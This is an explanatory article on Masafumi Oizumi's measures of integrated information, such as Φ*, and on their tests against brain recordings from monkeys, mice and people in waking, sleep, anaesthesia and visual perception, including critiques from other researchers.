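# Masafumi Oizumi's tests of integrated information theory on brain data

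## What integrated information theory predicts and how Oizumi made it measurable

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It claims that consciousness is integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently. IIT defines this quantity, Φ (phi), with a formula, and predicts when a brain is conscious, what it experiences and which of its regions take part. Nobody has computed Φ for a brain, but the Japanese neuroscientist Masafumi Oizumi has built substitutes that researchers can compute from brain recordings, and he and his colleagues have applied them to monkeys, mice and people.

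Oizumi studied physics at the University of Tokyo and took his doctorate there. According to *Masafumi Oizumi*, his profile in the Japanese researcher database researchmap, he then worked until 2017 in the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari's team at the RIKEN institute, with long stays in Tononi's laboratory in Wisconsin and Naotsugu Tsuchiya's at Monash University in Australia, and has held his present post at the University of Tokyo since April 2019. He also helped write the theory he is testing, as first author, with Larissa Albantakis and Tononi, of the 2014 paper that set out its third version, IIT 3.0.

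### Level, content and location

IIT makes predictions about the level, content and location of consciousness, and Tononi (2015) discusses all three in *Integrated information theory*. The level should follow Φ, which should drop when a person falls into dreamless sleep or goes under anaesthesia and recover when consciousness returns. The cortex stays about as active in sleep as in waking, so the amount of neural activity cannot explain the difference in consciousness. IIT explains it by how much the active parts constrain one another.

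The content of an experience should correspond to the pattern of those constraints. Each group of units that acts irreducibly as a group contributes its own part, and according to the theory, the whole arrangement of these contributions is what the experience is like. Similar experiences should therefore have similar arrangements, and sight and hearing should form separate clusters.

The theory predicts that consciousness arises only where integration peaks. Tononi's standard example is the cerebellum. It has four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex and is densely connected to it, yet damage to the cerebellum has no obvious effect on consciousness. His explanation is that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the specialised areas of the cortex interact quickly and effectively.

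IIT measures integration by partitioning a system, or splitting it into parts that do not overlap, and calculating how much information is lost. The loss depends on where the cut falls. In a network of two dense clusters joined by a single link, cutting the link loses little information, while cutting through a cluster loses a lot. IIT uses the cut that loses the least, called the minimum information partition, on the reasoning that a system is only as unified as the weakest connection between its parts. If any cut loses no information, Φ is zero.

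The same procedure then has to be run on every subsystem. A complex is a subsystem that is harder to divide than any larger subsystem containing it, and IIT places consciousness in the strongest complex. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version of the theory, gives a toy example with three units, a, B and C. Integrated information is 0.17 for the pair aB, 0.13 for all three units together and 0.04 for a alone. The pair is the complex, and C is outside it even though C interacts with both a and B.

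The best-known evidence for IIT is indirect and concerns the level of consciousness. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response. In conscious people the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep or anaesthesia it stays local or becomes stereotyped. In *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (2016), Oizumi, Amari and colleagues accepted this as support for the basic idea but pointed out that an index based on these responses measures the complexity of the response to one type of pulse, not integrated information. They proposed a closer measure, Φ* (phi star).

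### Why the original Φ does not work on recordings

Φ* starts from the formula of IIT 2.0, the version of 2008, because it is simpler than its successors. The formula rests on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Neuroscientists usually take the mutual information between a brain and a stimulus, that is, what an outside observer could learn about the stimulus from the neurons. IIT takes it between the system's present state and its own past state, a short time τ earlier. If X is the whole system and M₁, M₂ and so on are its parts, then

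Φ = I(X(t−τ); X(t)) − Σ I(Mᵢ(t−τ); Mᵢ(t)),

which is the information that the whole carries about its own past minus the sum of what each part carries about its own past. There is one further condition: the calculation must treat every possible past state as equally likely. This is the maximum entropy distribution, and its purpose is to capture what the system's mechanisms could do, whatever the system happens to do most of the time.

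That condition is hard to meet with real data. Electrodes record voltages, which vary continuously without fixed limits, and such variables have no unique maximum entropy distribution. The formula also requires the full transition matrix, the probability of passing from every possible state to every other. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 joint states and a matrix of about a million entries. Many of those states will never occur during an experiment, and forcing the brain into each of them by stimulation is far beyond current techniques.

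The number of partitions also makes integrated information hard to compute. A system of n units can be divided into two parts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is roughly nine billion billion for 64 electrodes, and there are even more ways to divide it into three or more parts. Later versions of the theory are harder still to compute. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, put the practical limit for the Φ of IIT 3.0 at about 10 to 12 elements.

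### Decoding the past with a false model

In 2011 Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proposed replacing the assumption of equally likely states with the distribution observed in the recording. The formula for Φ has two forms that are equivalent under the original assumption, one in terms of mutual information and one in terms of remaining uncertainty. With observed data the two forms give different values because the parts' past states are now correlated, so the proposal produced two measures. Φ_I is the mutual information of the whole minus the sum for the parts. Φ_H is the uncertainty about the past that remains when one looks at each part separately, summed over the parts, minus the uncertainty that remains when one looks at the whole.

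Oizumi and his co-authors tested Φ_I and Φ_H against two requirements that follow from the meaning of integrated information. It should never be negative, since the parts alone cannot generate more information than the whole. It should never exceed the information in the whole, since a system cannot integrate information it does not have. Φ_I can be negative, and Φ_H can exceed the information in the whole.

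Their alternative treats the problem as one of guessing. Suppose that a decoder sees the present state of the system and has to infer the past state. The best possible decoder uses the true probabilities p(X(t) | X(t−τ)), including every influence of one part on another. This is matched decoding, and the information it extracts is the ordinary mutual information, I. Now give the decoder a false model, in which each part depends only on its own past:

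q(X(t) | X(t−τ)) = p(M₁(t) | M₁(t−τ)) × p(M₂(t) | M₂(t−τ)) × …

The decoder sees the same data as before but interprets them as if the parts were independent. This is mismatched decoding, a concept from the theory of communication, and the information it extracts is I*. The measure is the difference:

Φ* = I − I*

In words, Φ* is the information about the system's past that goes missing when one ignores the interactions between the parts.

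Φ* satisfies both limits, 0 ≤ Φ* ≤ I. No decoder can extract more information than one with the true model, so I* is at most I and Φ* cannot be negative. The false model q has an exponent, β, which sets how much weight the decoder gives to its evidence, and the definition of I* uses whichever β extracts the most information. At β = 0 the decoder ignores the present state and extracts no information, so I* is at least 0 and Φ* cannot exceed I. Oizumi and colleagues also proved that Φ* equals the Φ of IIT 2.0 if one restores the maximum entropy distribution.

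One obstacle remains, which is that the sums in I and I* run over all possible states. The authors get round it by assuming that the signals follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A Gaussian system has no statistical structure beyond its means and covariances, so I reduces to a ratio of determinants,

I = ½ ln( |Σ(X(t−τ))| / |Σ(X(t−τ) | X(t))| ),

where Σ(X(t−τ)) is the covariance matrix of the past state and Σ(X(t−τ) | X(t)) is what remains of it once the present is known. I* has a similar closed form for any given β, which leaves a search for the best value of a single number. For 64 channels the whole calculation needs about 6,200 distinct covariances, and a few minutes of recording can supply them. The price is that Φ* in this form registers only linear relations between signals, and that the statistics must hold steady over the stretch of data in question.

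In *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018), Mediano, Seth and Barrett found an error in the Gaussian expression for I* in a 2015 preprint by Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*. Their simulations still matched the preprint's, and the expression in the 2016 journal version is algebraically equivalent to the corrected one.

### An example with two units

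The smallest useful model has two units that influence themselves and each other:

X(t) = A X(t−1) + noise

Every entry of the matrix A is a, so the next value of each unit is a times the sum of both current values, plus noise of variance 1. The noise terms of the two units have correlation c, as if both units received input from a common source. The table gives the measures for three settings in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

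| Coupling a | Noise correlation c | I | Φ* | Φ_I | Φ_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | −0.51 | infinite |

With a = 0 there are no connections, so the present carries no information about the past and the upper limit on integrated information is zero. Φ* and Φ_I are correctly zero. Φ_H is wrongly positive because the two units' shared noise makes their activity correlated. Its value is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = −½ ln(0.19) ≈ 0.83 nats.

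With a = 0.4, the system carries 0.51 nats of information about its past, whatever the value of c. When the noise is independent, all the measures are positive and within bounds. As c rises, the two units become more alike, and at c = 1 they are identical. Each unit then follows its own past with a coefficient of 0.8 and carries −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats, which is all the information the pair carries. Φ_I subtracts the information in each unit from the information in the pair, which gives 0.51 − 2 × 0.51 = −0.51 nats.

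Φ* avoids the double subtraction. The false model treats the two identical units as independent and so gives their evidence twice the weight it should, but setting β to ½ corrects this exactly. The decoder therefore loses no information by ignoring the interaction, and Φ* is 0. Φ_I and Φ_H also went outside their limits in recordings from an awake monkey, so their failures are not confined to toy models.

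### How Φ* fares against other measures

A good measure must do more than satisfy the two bounds. Mediano and colleagues compared six candidates on the two-unit model and on eight-node networks, and no two agreed in every case. Φ* was among the three best. In the two-unit model it rose with connection strength and fell as the noise became more correlated. In random networks it peaked at an intermediate density of connections, as it should if integration requires parts to be both distinct and connected. Φ_I behaved erratically. Φ_G, a later measure that Oizumi developed with Tsuchiya and Amari from the geometry of probability distributions, responded mainly to connection strength and hardly to noise correlation.

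Other results from the same comparison are less favourable to Φ*. It rose with noise correlation in the random eight-node networks but fell with it in the two-unit networks. It was also higher for a simple one-way ring than for networks with more complex layouts. A change in Φ* between two brain states could therefore reflect a change in connections or in shared input, and whether shared input raises or lowers Φ* depends on the network.

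While these simulations compared the candidates with one another, Nilsen and colleagues compared them with the Φ of IIT 3.0. They used nearly two thousand random networks of three to six on-off units, small enough to calculate Φ exactly. Because Φ in IIT 3.0 depends on the network's state, they took its highest value across states. The rank correlation between this peak Φ and Φ* was 0.82. It fell to 0.70 when they removed the networks with a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1, which were mostly reducible systems and simple loops. One cluster of networks had a high Φ* but a low Φ. The researchers concluded that such measures may be useful for comparing groups of networks but are unreliable for any single network. The test also favored Φ* more than a test on a brain would, because the researchers put each network into every possible state before collecting the data.

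### Does a result with Φ* test the theory?

The main objection to Φ* is that it measures a different kind of thing from the theory's Φ. Φ* describes what a system's activity is usually like. IIT is about causal power, so Albantakis and colleagues define integrated information by intervening on the system, setting it to each possible state with equal weight and determining what follows. They explicitly rule out using an observed distribution. The two-unit model shows how much this difference can matter. The connections are the same at c = 0 and c = 1, and in both cases an experimenter who pushed one unit would see the other move at the next step. Yet Φ* falls from 0.15 to 0, because at c = 1 the units never differ in the recorded activity, so their separate effects can't be identified from the data.

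Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ* and its relatives are not even approximations to Φ. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error, as when Newton's laws are used in place of Einstein's to calculate a rocket's flight. In their view, Φ has no defined value for a brain, because the formula requires the next state to depend only on the present state, whereas brain activity under the usual descriptions also depends on earlier states. They prefer to call these measures proxies, and compare using them to using gross domestic product as a stand-in for the standard of living.

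The same authors separate two versions of the theory, a distinction that dates from 2022. Strong IIT identifies every conscious experience with the quantities in the formulas. In weak IIT, researchers look for measurable correlates of consciousness that hold in particular experiments, without making claims about what consciousness is. Work with Φ* belongs to weak IIT under this distinction.

Leung and Tsuchiya (2023), in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, replied that the category of weak IIT is too broad. Some measures, such as the index from magnetic pulses, are described in terms of "information" and "integration" but don't use IIT's mathematics. With others, researchers keep as much of the framework as the data allow and state what they have given up. Leung and Tsuchiya call this second approach aspirational IIT, and count Oizumi's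 work on the search for complexes and on the content of perception as examples. Tsuchiya co-wrote the Φ* paper and has an interest in the answer, but the distinction is fair, because Φ* compares a whole with its parts across a partition, the central operation in IIT, and the pulse index does not.

Barrett and his co-authors are nonetheless right that experiments with Φ* test an idea drawn from IIT and not the theory itself. If Φ* falls when an animal loses consciousness, that supports the idea that consciousness goes with integration, but it also supports rival theories that predict a breakdown of communication within the cortex. If Φ* doesn't fall, a defender of IIT can blame the measure, because it tracks Φ only loosely even in six-unit networks.

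On its *Research* page, Oizumi Lab similarly calls IIT its "primary working hypothesis" and a starting point. It describes its main task as removing the theoretical and computational obstacles that keep such theories from being tested scientifically. The page groups the lab's research on consciousness under quality, level and location, the three things IIT makes predictions about.

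## Monkey and mouse recordings in wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia

In a 2012 abstract for a conference in Brisbane, *Measuring the level of consciousness based on the amount of integrated information*, Oizumi, Yanagawa and colleagues reported an early test of the prediction that integrated information falls with the loss of consciousness. They used electrocorticography (ECoG) to record electrical activity from 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain in four monkeys, before and after injecting anaesthetic drugs, and applied a new measure of integrated information. In the 8–24 Hz band, the measure dropped sharply when the monkeys lost consciousness.

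The abstract did not go through peer review. It omits the names of the drugs, the size of the drop and the formula for the measure. It also covers only one frequency band, and later studies found that integration can fall in some bands while it rises in others. Oizumi Lab's list of key publications includes no full paper on the result.

### Φ* in waking monkeys

The 2016 paper on Φ* used the same kind of recording. Oizumi and colleagues implanted 128 platinum electrodes, 5 mm apart, over the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes of the left hemisphere of four macaques. They took the difference between neighbouring electrodes to reduce noise, which left 64 signals. They estimated the covariances of these signals in two-second windows, averaged them over 600 seconds and calculated each measure for lags between 1 and 500 ms.

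The information that the signals carried about their own past fell steadily as the lag grew. Φ* peaked at a lag of about 20 ms and always stayed within its bounds. Both older measures violated their bounds. Φ_I was negative at short lags, and Φ_H remained large at long lags even as the total information approached zero. A plausible explanation for the peak in Φ* is that after 1 ms a signal has hardly changed, so its own past predicts it well and the other signals add little, while after 500 ms little information is left to integrate.

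This analysis shows that Φ* behaves properly on real signals, but it does not test the prediction about consciousness because the data came only from awake monkeys.

The researchers also avoided searching for the minimum information partition by treating each of the 64 signals as a separate part. Ignoring every interaction loses the most information, so the result is an upper bound on Φ*. Using this shortcut to compare waking with anaesthesia could be misleading, because a brain that had broken up into isolated regions might still score highly due to the interactions inside each region.

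Even in a full search, cuts are hard to compare fairly, because a cut into many parts loses more information than a cut into a few, and a cut into equal halves tends to lose more than one that separates a single electrode from the rest. IIT 2.0 corrects for this with a normalisation factor based on the entropy of the parts, but the entropy of a continuous signal can be negative, which can make the factor negative too. Oizumi and his co-authors left the choice of a better correction open.

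Sekizawa, Ito and Oizumi (2023), in *Decomposing Thermodynamic Dissipation of Linear Langevin Systems via Oscillatory Modes*, later compared waking and anaesthetised monkeys by their rate of entropy production, which measures how much the statistics of a process would change if time ran backwards. They proved that, in a linear system with noise, the part of this rate that persists in a steady state is a sum of contributions from separate oscillations. Each contribution depends on the oscillation's power multiplied by the square of its frequency. Under anaesthesia, the contribution of delta waves (0.5–4 Hz) rose and that of faster waves such as theta (4–7 Hz) fell, consistently across monkeys. Entropy production is not a Φ-type measure, because calculating it does not involve comparing a whole with its parts.

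### Networks of single neurons in mice

Each ECoG electrode picks up the combined activity of many cells. In February 2026, Daiki Kiyooka, Ikumi Oomoto, Jun Kitazono, Masanori Murayama, Oizumi and others published a study in *Cell Reports* that followed individual cells. Yokohama City University's *Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules* (2026) reports that they recorded about 10,000 neurons across several cortical regions in awake, sleeping and anaesthetised mice.

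The experiment used calcium imaging, in which neurons change in brightness when they are active. Murayama's team at the research institute RIKEN had built a microscope whose 3 mm by 3 mm field of view covers more than ten regions of a mouse's cortex. Murayama's *High-speed, Large-FOV Ca²⁺ Imaging Reveals Functional Cortical Network Architecture* (2025) describes an earlier demonstration in which the microscope recorded about 16,000 neurons at 15 images a second. The hardest part of the new experiment was getting the mice to sleep under the microscope. Murayama said in JST's *RIKEN investigates changes in neural connections between unconscious and conscious states* (2026) that even minor stimuli kept the mice awake, and that the team trained them repeatedly.

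The researchers built a network for each state from the correlations between the neurons' activity. They then calculated its modularity, which is how far a network divides into groups that are densely linked inside and weakly linked to one another. In its usual form,

Q = (share of links that fall inside groups) − (share expected by chance),

where chance means placing the links at random while each neuron keeps its number of links. Take two groups of ten neurons in which every neuron is linked to all the others in its group. That makes 90 links inside the groups. If 10 more links join the groups, 90% of all links fall inside, chance would put 50% there, and Q is 0.40. With 30 links between the groups, Q drops to 0.25.

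Modularity was higher in both sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness, with stronger connections within groups and weaker connections between them. RIKEN's press release on the study, *意識・無意識脳での神経のつながり方の可視化に成功* (2026), suggests that this could explain why a sleeping brain responds to a sound or touch without perceiving it, since the information does not travel efficiently between groups.

The team also asked which neurons were responsible for the change. They sorted the neurons by degree, the number of other neurons each one was linked to. Neurons of intermediate degree accounted for the difference between states. Hub neurons, which have the highest degree, did not, although they contributed a lot to the structure of the network.

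In all three states, neurons from different groups lay side by side, and each group extended across several regions of cortex. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activity with that of about 40 neighbours, to imitate a coarser recording, the groups became localised. RIKEN's explanation is that each neuron's activity carries a little information about its position, and averaging over neighbours accumulates this information.

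At this coarser scale, however, the states no longer differed consistently in modularity. This fits poorly with earlier work using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in much larger patches of brain. In *Dynamic reconfiguration, fragmentation and integration of whole-brain modular structure*, for instance, higher doses of the anaesthetic isoflurane produced more modules, and more isolated ones, in the brains of non-human primates. JST describes the mouse result as consistent with fMRI. The rise in modularity among single neurons does go in the same direction, but the averaged data did not reproduce it. One possible reason is that fMRI covers the whole brain, while the microscope covered a window of nine square millimetres.

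### What modularity says about integrated information

Modularity and Φ are different measures, and low modularity does not guarantee high integration. If all neurons fired in unison, every pair would be correlated, so the network would have no modules and Q would be zero. Φ* would also be zero, as it was for the two identical units. Correlations also do not capture time or direction, and a common input can produce them between neurons that do not affect each other.

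The mouse result still fits IIT's prediction. The minimum information partition of a modular network is likely to run between modules, so if the links between modules weaken, the cut should lose less information and Φ should fall. However, the researchers did not calculate how much information any cut would lose.

Tononi's argument for integration relies on activity staying about the same, but the neurons were less active overall in sleep and anaesthesia. The amount of activity may therefore explain part of the difference in modularity, which weakens the inference from modularity to consciousness.

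The mouse study also lacks data on rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage in which people most often report vivid dreams. The mice had so little of it that the researchers left it out. People can be conscious in REM sleep without being awake, so if integration follows consciousness, it should remain fairly high during this stage. Earlier evidence, cited in *Functional connectivity drifts during sleep as a marker of fluctuations*, suggests that brain networks disintegrate in non-REM sleep but not in REM sleep. Without REM data, the mouse study cannot show whether modularity follows consciousness or merely wakefulness.

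### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have applied Φ-type measures to anaesthesia, with mixed results. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, analysed scalp recordings from 19 volunteers, of whom ten received ketamine and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. They drew 600 random sets of eight channels, found the minimum information partition of each set and averaged the results. With both drug regimens, integrated information fell in the alpha band (8–13 Hz) but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands.

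Under deep isoflurane anaesthesia, the brain alternates between bursts of strong activity and near silence. Integrated information was close to zero during the silences, as IIT predicts, but during the bursts it was at least as high as in waking. Kim and colleagues concluded that their estimate of Φ was not enough by itself to distinguish all the states.

Their main measure was a version of Φ_H, which shared noise can inflate. They tried to correct for this by subtracting the values they got from shuffled data. They also tried Φ*, the one Φ-type measure that stays within its theoretical bounds, but it did no better here. It showed a similar pattern across the states, except that it stayed well above zero during the silences.

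The same study offers some support for treating modularity as a sign of low integration. In the alpha band, states with more modules had less integrated information, with a correlation of −0.87. The theta and beta bands showed the same relation, but delta and gamma did not.

*Large-Scale Information Flow in Conscious and Unconscious States*, an ECoG study of monkeys, found a similar division between frequencies. In the unconscious state, interactions across the brain weakened in the alpha and beta bands, while new ones emerged in the theta and gamma bands. The researchers wrote that their results "half supported" the idea that consciousness depends on integration. The drop that Oizumi reported in 2012 is more credible because both of these studies also found drops in that frequency range. But IIT gives no reason to count only those frequencies.

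*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the broadest test, covering four species. It uses fMRI and a measure called Φ_R, which adds back one copy of the shared information that Φ_I subtracts twice. For the two identical units in the earlier model, this raises the result from −0.51 nats to zero, the same value as Φ*.

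The table compares Φ_R under anaesthesia with the older whole-minus-sum measure, which has the same form as Φ_I.

| Species | Awake | Anaesthetised | Φ_R | Older measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 people | The same 15, sevoflurane | Fell | No change |
| Macaque | 24 scans | 56 scans: sevoflurane, propofol or ketamine | Fell with each drug | No change |
| Marmoset | 48 scans | 144 scans: isoflurane, sevoflurane or propofol | Fell with each drug | Rose |
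| Mouse | 10 mice | 19 on halothane, 14 on medetomidine–isoflurane | Fell with halothane only | Rose |

The exception in mice disappeared when the researchers used sets of six regions instead of pairs. In people, Φ_R rose again when they recovered.

An experiment on two macaques helps to rule out side effects of the drugs. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus, deep in the brain, woke the animals and raised Φ_R while they were still receiving propofol. Strong stimulation of a nearby control site did neither, but weak stimulation there raised Φ_R somewhat without waking the animal, so Φ_R did not match behaviour perfectly.

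Luppi and colleagues then tested how well four measures predicted the macaques' alertness on a scale from 0 to 11. Together the measures explained 57% of the variance, and Φ_R accounted for about half of that. Φ_R has performed much better than the older measures, which suggests that some earlier failures came from faulty formulas. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* also supports this explanation. In people under propofol and patients with severe brain injuries, Φ_R fell in certain regions, while the original formula showed no consistent fall.

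Φ_R still does not closely match the integration the theory describes. The main analysis averaged it over pairs of regions, so it measures how integrated the pairs are, not whether the brain as a whole is hard to divide. The signals also reflect blood flow, which changes over seconds, whereas Φ* in monkey ECoG peaked at 20 ms. Ketamine is also a difficult case because people who were unresponsive under it often report vivid dreams afterwards, so a measure of consciousness arguably should not fall as it does with other anaesthetics.

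The evidence from sleep is weaker. In the fMRI study *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* (2024), Φ-type measures decreased as sleep deepened, but only under limited analysis conditions.

### Do these results favour IIT over its rivals?

*Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”* lists four accounts of anaesthesia, besides IIT, that directly or indirectly support the idea that anaesthetics disrupt integration. One of them is George Mashour's "cognitive unbinding". None of the four requires consciousness to be identical with integrated information.

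The evidence from studies of Φ_R also fits easily with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a central network gathers it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. *A synergistic workspace* interprets the fall in Φ_R as a failure of the regions through which information enters that network. It treats integrated information as a marker of consciousness without assuming that the two are the same.

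Luppi and colleagues found that net information flow, which measures how unequally two regions influence each other, fell along with integration under anaesthesia and recovered on waking. It explained less than half as much of the variation in alertness as Φ_R did, which favours integration, but not IIT specifically.

A more demanding test would use a prediction that depends on comparing a whole with its parts. Oizumi planned one in a project on split brains that ran from 2018 to 2021. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and some patients then behave as if each hemisphere had its own consciousness. IIT predicts that as the connection weakens, integrated information in the whole brain falls, and that one complex becomes two once it drops below the value within each hemisphere. A theory in which consciousness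 simply declines with integration would not predict a split at that point.

In the project's final report, *Elucidating the mechanisms of split-brain by the information-theoretic analysis of brain activity*, Oizumi (2022) demonstrated the transition in a simulated network of 128 units. The plan was for Yutaka Komura of Kyoto University to look for it in monkeys by recording ECoG before and after cutting the corpus callosum, and to test whether the animals could still compare a shape in the left half of their visual field with one in the right.

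Komura designed the task, began training the animals and developed new electrodes, but the pandemic interrupted the experiments in 2020, and the team could not obtain suitable monkeys. According to the report's English summary, the team recorded monkey ECoG data, but according to the detailed account in Japanese, the recordings were incomplete when the project ended and the team did not carry out the planned split-brain analysis. The project did produce fast algorithms for finding complexes, which the group tried on existing monkey recordings, a map of the mouse brain and human fMRI.

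## Human electrocorticography and the content of visual perception

The studies of sleep and anaesthesia tested IIT's predictions about the level of consciousness. IIT also predicts that experiences with similar content correspond to similar patterns of integrated information. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues tested a reduced form of this prediction in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (2017) by comparing ECoG recordings with what people reported seeing.

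The subjects were six patients at the University of Iowa whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor them for seizures. Each patient had a grid of electrodes over the side of the temporal lobe, on the left in four patients and on the right in two. Five also had strips on the underside of the brain, which includes the fusiform gyrus, a fold of cortex important for seeing faces. The researchers left out frontal and deep electrodes and did not record within 48 hours of a major seizure.

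### Separating the percept from the image

When people see every image they are shown, brain activity that matches their experience also matches the image, so it is unclear which one the activity reflects. The researchers therefore used two tasks in which people often fail to see a face in front of them, and a third with plainly visible images.

In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a face while the other sees a rapid series of colourful shapes, which often keeps the face out of awareness. Each trial had two 200 ms intervals, only one of which contained a face. The patients said which one it was and rated the face's visibility on a four-point scale. The researchers counted the top two ratings as seen and the bottom two as unseen. Haun and colleagues report that, at medium contrast, patient 153 saw the face on 31 trials and missed it on 33. The patient picked the right interval on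 29 of the seen trials but only 18 of the unseen ones, which is close to guessing. The visual input was the same on seen and unseen trials, so it cannot explain a difference in brain activity between them.

In backward masking, a face appears for about 13 ms and a patch of visual noise soon follows, which can make the face invisible. Patients reported which of four locations the face had appeared in and which of three expressions it had. The researchers counted a trial as seen if both answers were right, which would happen by chance one time in twelve, and as unseen if the location was wrong. They discarded trials with the right location but the wrong expression.

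In the unmasked task, patients looked at faces, upside-down faces, houses, tools and abstract shapes. Each image appeared for 500 ms, long enough that the patients almost certainly saw it. Four patients did each task, but only patient 153 did all three.

### How to compute an integrated information pattern

The calculation starts with four neighbouring channels, A, B, C and D, each the voltage difference between two adjacent electrodes. The researchers estimated the covariances of these signals in 200 ms windows and averaged them over three trials on which the patient had the same kind of experience. They then calculated Φ* for every group of two or more channels. Φ* is the information about the past that is lost when one ignores the interactions between parts of the group.

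| Size of group | Number of groups | Ways to cut each group |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels | 6 | 1 |
| Three channels | 4 | 4 |
| Four channels | 1 | 14 |

This makes 11 groups and 36 cuts, few enough to try them all, whereas the analysis of 64 channels in monkeys had to settle for an upper bound. To compare cuts into different numbers of parts, the researchers divided the Φ* of each cut by

N = (m − 1) × min H(Mₖ),

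where m is the number of parts and min H(Mₖ) is the entropy of the part with the least entropy. The cut with the smallest ratio is the minimum information partition, and the value for the group is the ordinary Φ* across that cut, without the division. This is the correction from IIT 2.0 that works poorly for continuous signals. The entropy of a voltage depends on the unit of measurement, so changing from microvolts to millivolts could change which cut has the smallest ratio.

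The 11 values together are the integrated information pattern. They form a hierarchy, because the larger groups contain the smaller ones. When patient 153 saw a face, for example, Φ* was highest for the group ACD. Adding B lowered it, because B interacted only weakly with the other three and cutting it off lost little information. Entropy and mutual information roughly add up as a group grows, so adding a member does not lower them in this way.

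Haun and colleagues suggest how such a hierarchy could correspond to an experience. If one population of neurons responded to eyes, another to noses and another to mouths, Φ* for a pair would correspond to two features seen together, and Φ* for the larger groups would correspond to the features bound into a face. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not know what any of their channels responded to.

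They calculated patterns for time lags of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 ms and for every position of the four-channel window on each patient's electrodes. For the main analysis, they chose the position and lag at which a group's Φ* rose most after an image appeared, averaged over all images. They made this choice separately for 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode area (side or underside). Four of the five patients with electrodes on the underside had their highest value there over the fusiform gyrus.

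### How well the patterns matched what people saw

Patient 153 gave the clearest result. When the patient saw a face, the patterns over the right fusiform gyrus were larger, generally peaked at ACD, and had a similar shape in all three tasks. When the flashing shapes hid the face, the patterns were smaller and peaked at ABC, much as they did in intervals without a face.

To check this objectively and in all the patients, the researchers measured how similar the patterns were and placed them in a four-dimensional space, with similar patterns close together. They used 70% of the data to find the centre of each category, such as "seen face". They then drew a growing circle around each centre and counted how many of the remaining patterns inside it belonged to the category and how many did not. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots correct inclusions against false ones. It is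 0.5 at chance and 1 if the categories separate perfectly. Haun and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it fits no weights, although it uses the category labels to find the centres.

They ran the same analysis on patterns of mutual information and of entropy for the same 11 groups. At most positions on the brain, all three kinds of pattern performed at chance. Most of the patterns with an AUC above 0.6 were Φ* patterns. At the positions chosen for the main analysis, Φ* also had the highest average score in each task.

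Φ* had a modest advantage. The AUC scores appear only in graphs, whose axes for the main analysis run from 0.50 to 0.70, so Φ* was far from perfect and led by less than 0.2. It did significantly better than mutual information and entropy (p < 0.001 for each), which did not differ significantly from each other. The F values imply that the choice of measure accounted for about 7% of the variance left after the other factors, while differences between patients accounted for about 36% on the same scale. The test also counted successive time windows as separate observations, although neighbouring windows overlapped by half, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. There were only six patients, and their electrodes lay in different places, so it is hard to say how far the result would hold in other people.

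The most informative comparison used only the flash suppression trials with a medium-contrast face, where the visual input never changed. Three patients had enough data for it. Patient 147 had electrodes on the side, and patients 153 and 168 had them on both the side and the underside. In all three, Φ* patterns distinguished seen from unseen faces better than the other two kinds of pattern did.

### Objections and replies

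Haun and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the channels with the largest rise in Φ* could give Φ* an unfair advantage, so they repeated the analysis with channels chosen by mutual information or entropy. Scores were generally lower, but Φ* still had the highest. Φ* also did better in the search over all positions, which involved no channel selection, so selection does not explain its whole advantage.

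In the peer review published with the article, one reviewer asked what happened in areas that do not process faces. The authors replied that, among patient 153's electrodes on the side of the brain, Φ* rose most over the supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, but the patterns there did not reflect what the patient saw at all. A high Φ* therefore does not guarantee a match with experience. The authors suggested that this area might lie outside the complex, the subsystem in which IIT places consciousness, but called this a conjecture. They had no way to find the complex, and estimated that applying their method to all the channels would take millions of years.

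The authors give two reasons why the study is not a direct test of IIT. First, according to the theory, a pattern in four neighbouring channels belongs to an experience only if it is part of a much larger structure that extends across the cortex, and the study did not measure that structure. Second, each electrode sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, while the units that matter for IIT may be much smaller.

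Another reviewer objected that to show that Φ* follows consciousness and not just perception, one would have to show that it does worse than the other measures when the brain processes a stimulus unconsciously. The authors agreed but had no suitable data. The reviewer also asked about blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can avoid obstacles that they say they cannot see. The authors wrote that it would be "very bad news for our hypothesis" if the patterns still matched the unseen objects, but they predicted that such activity would lie outside the complex. Until someone can locate the complex, that reply would protect the theory from almost any result of this kind.

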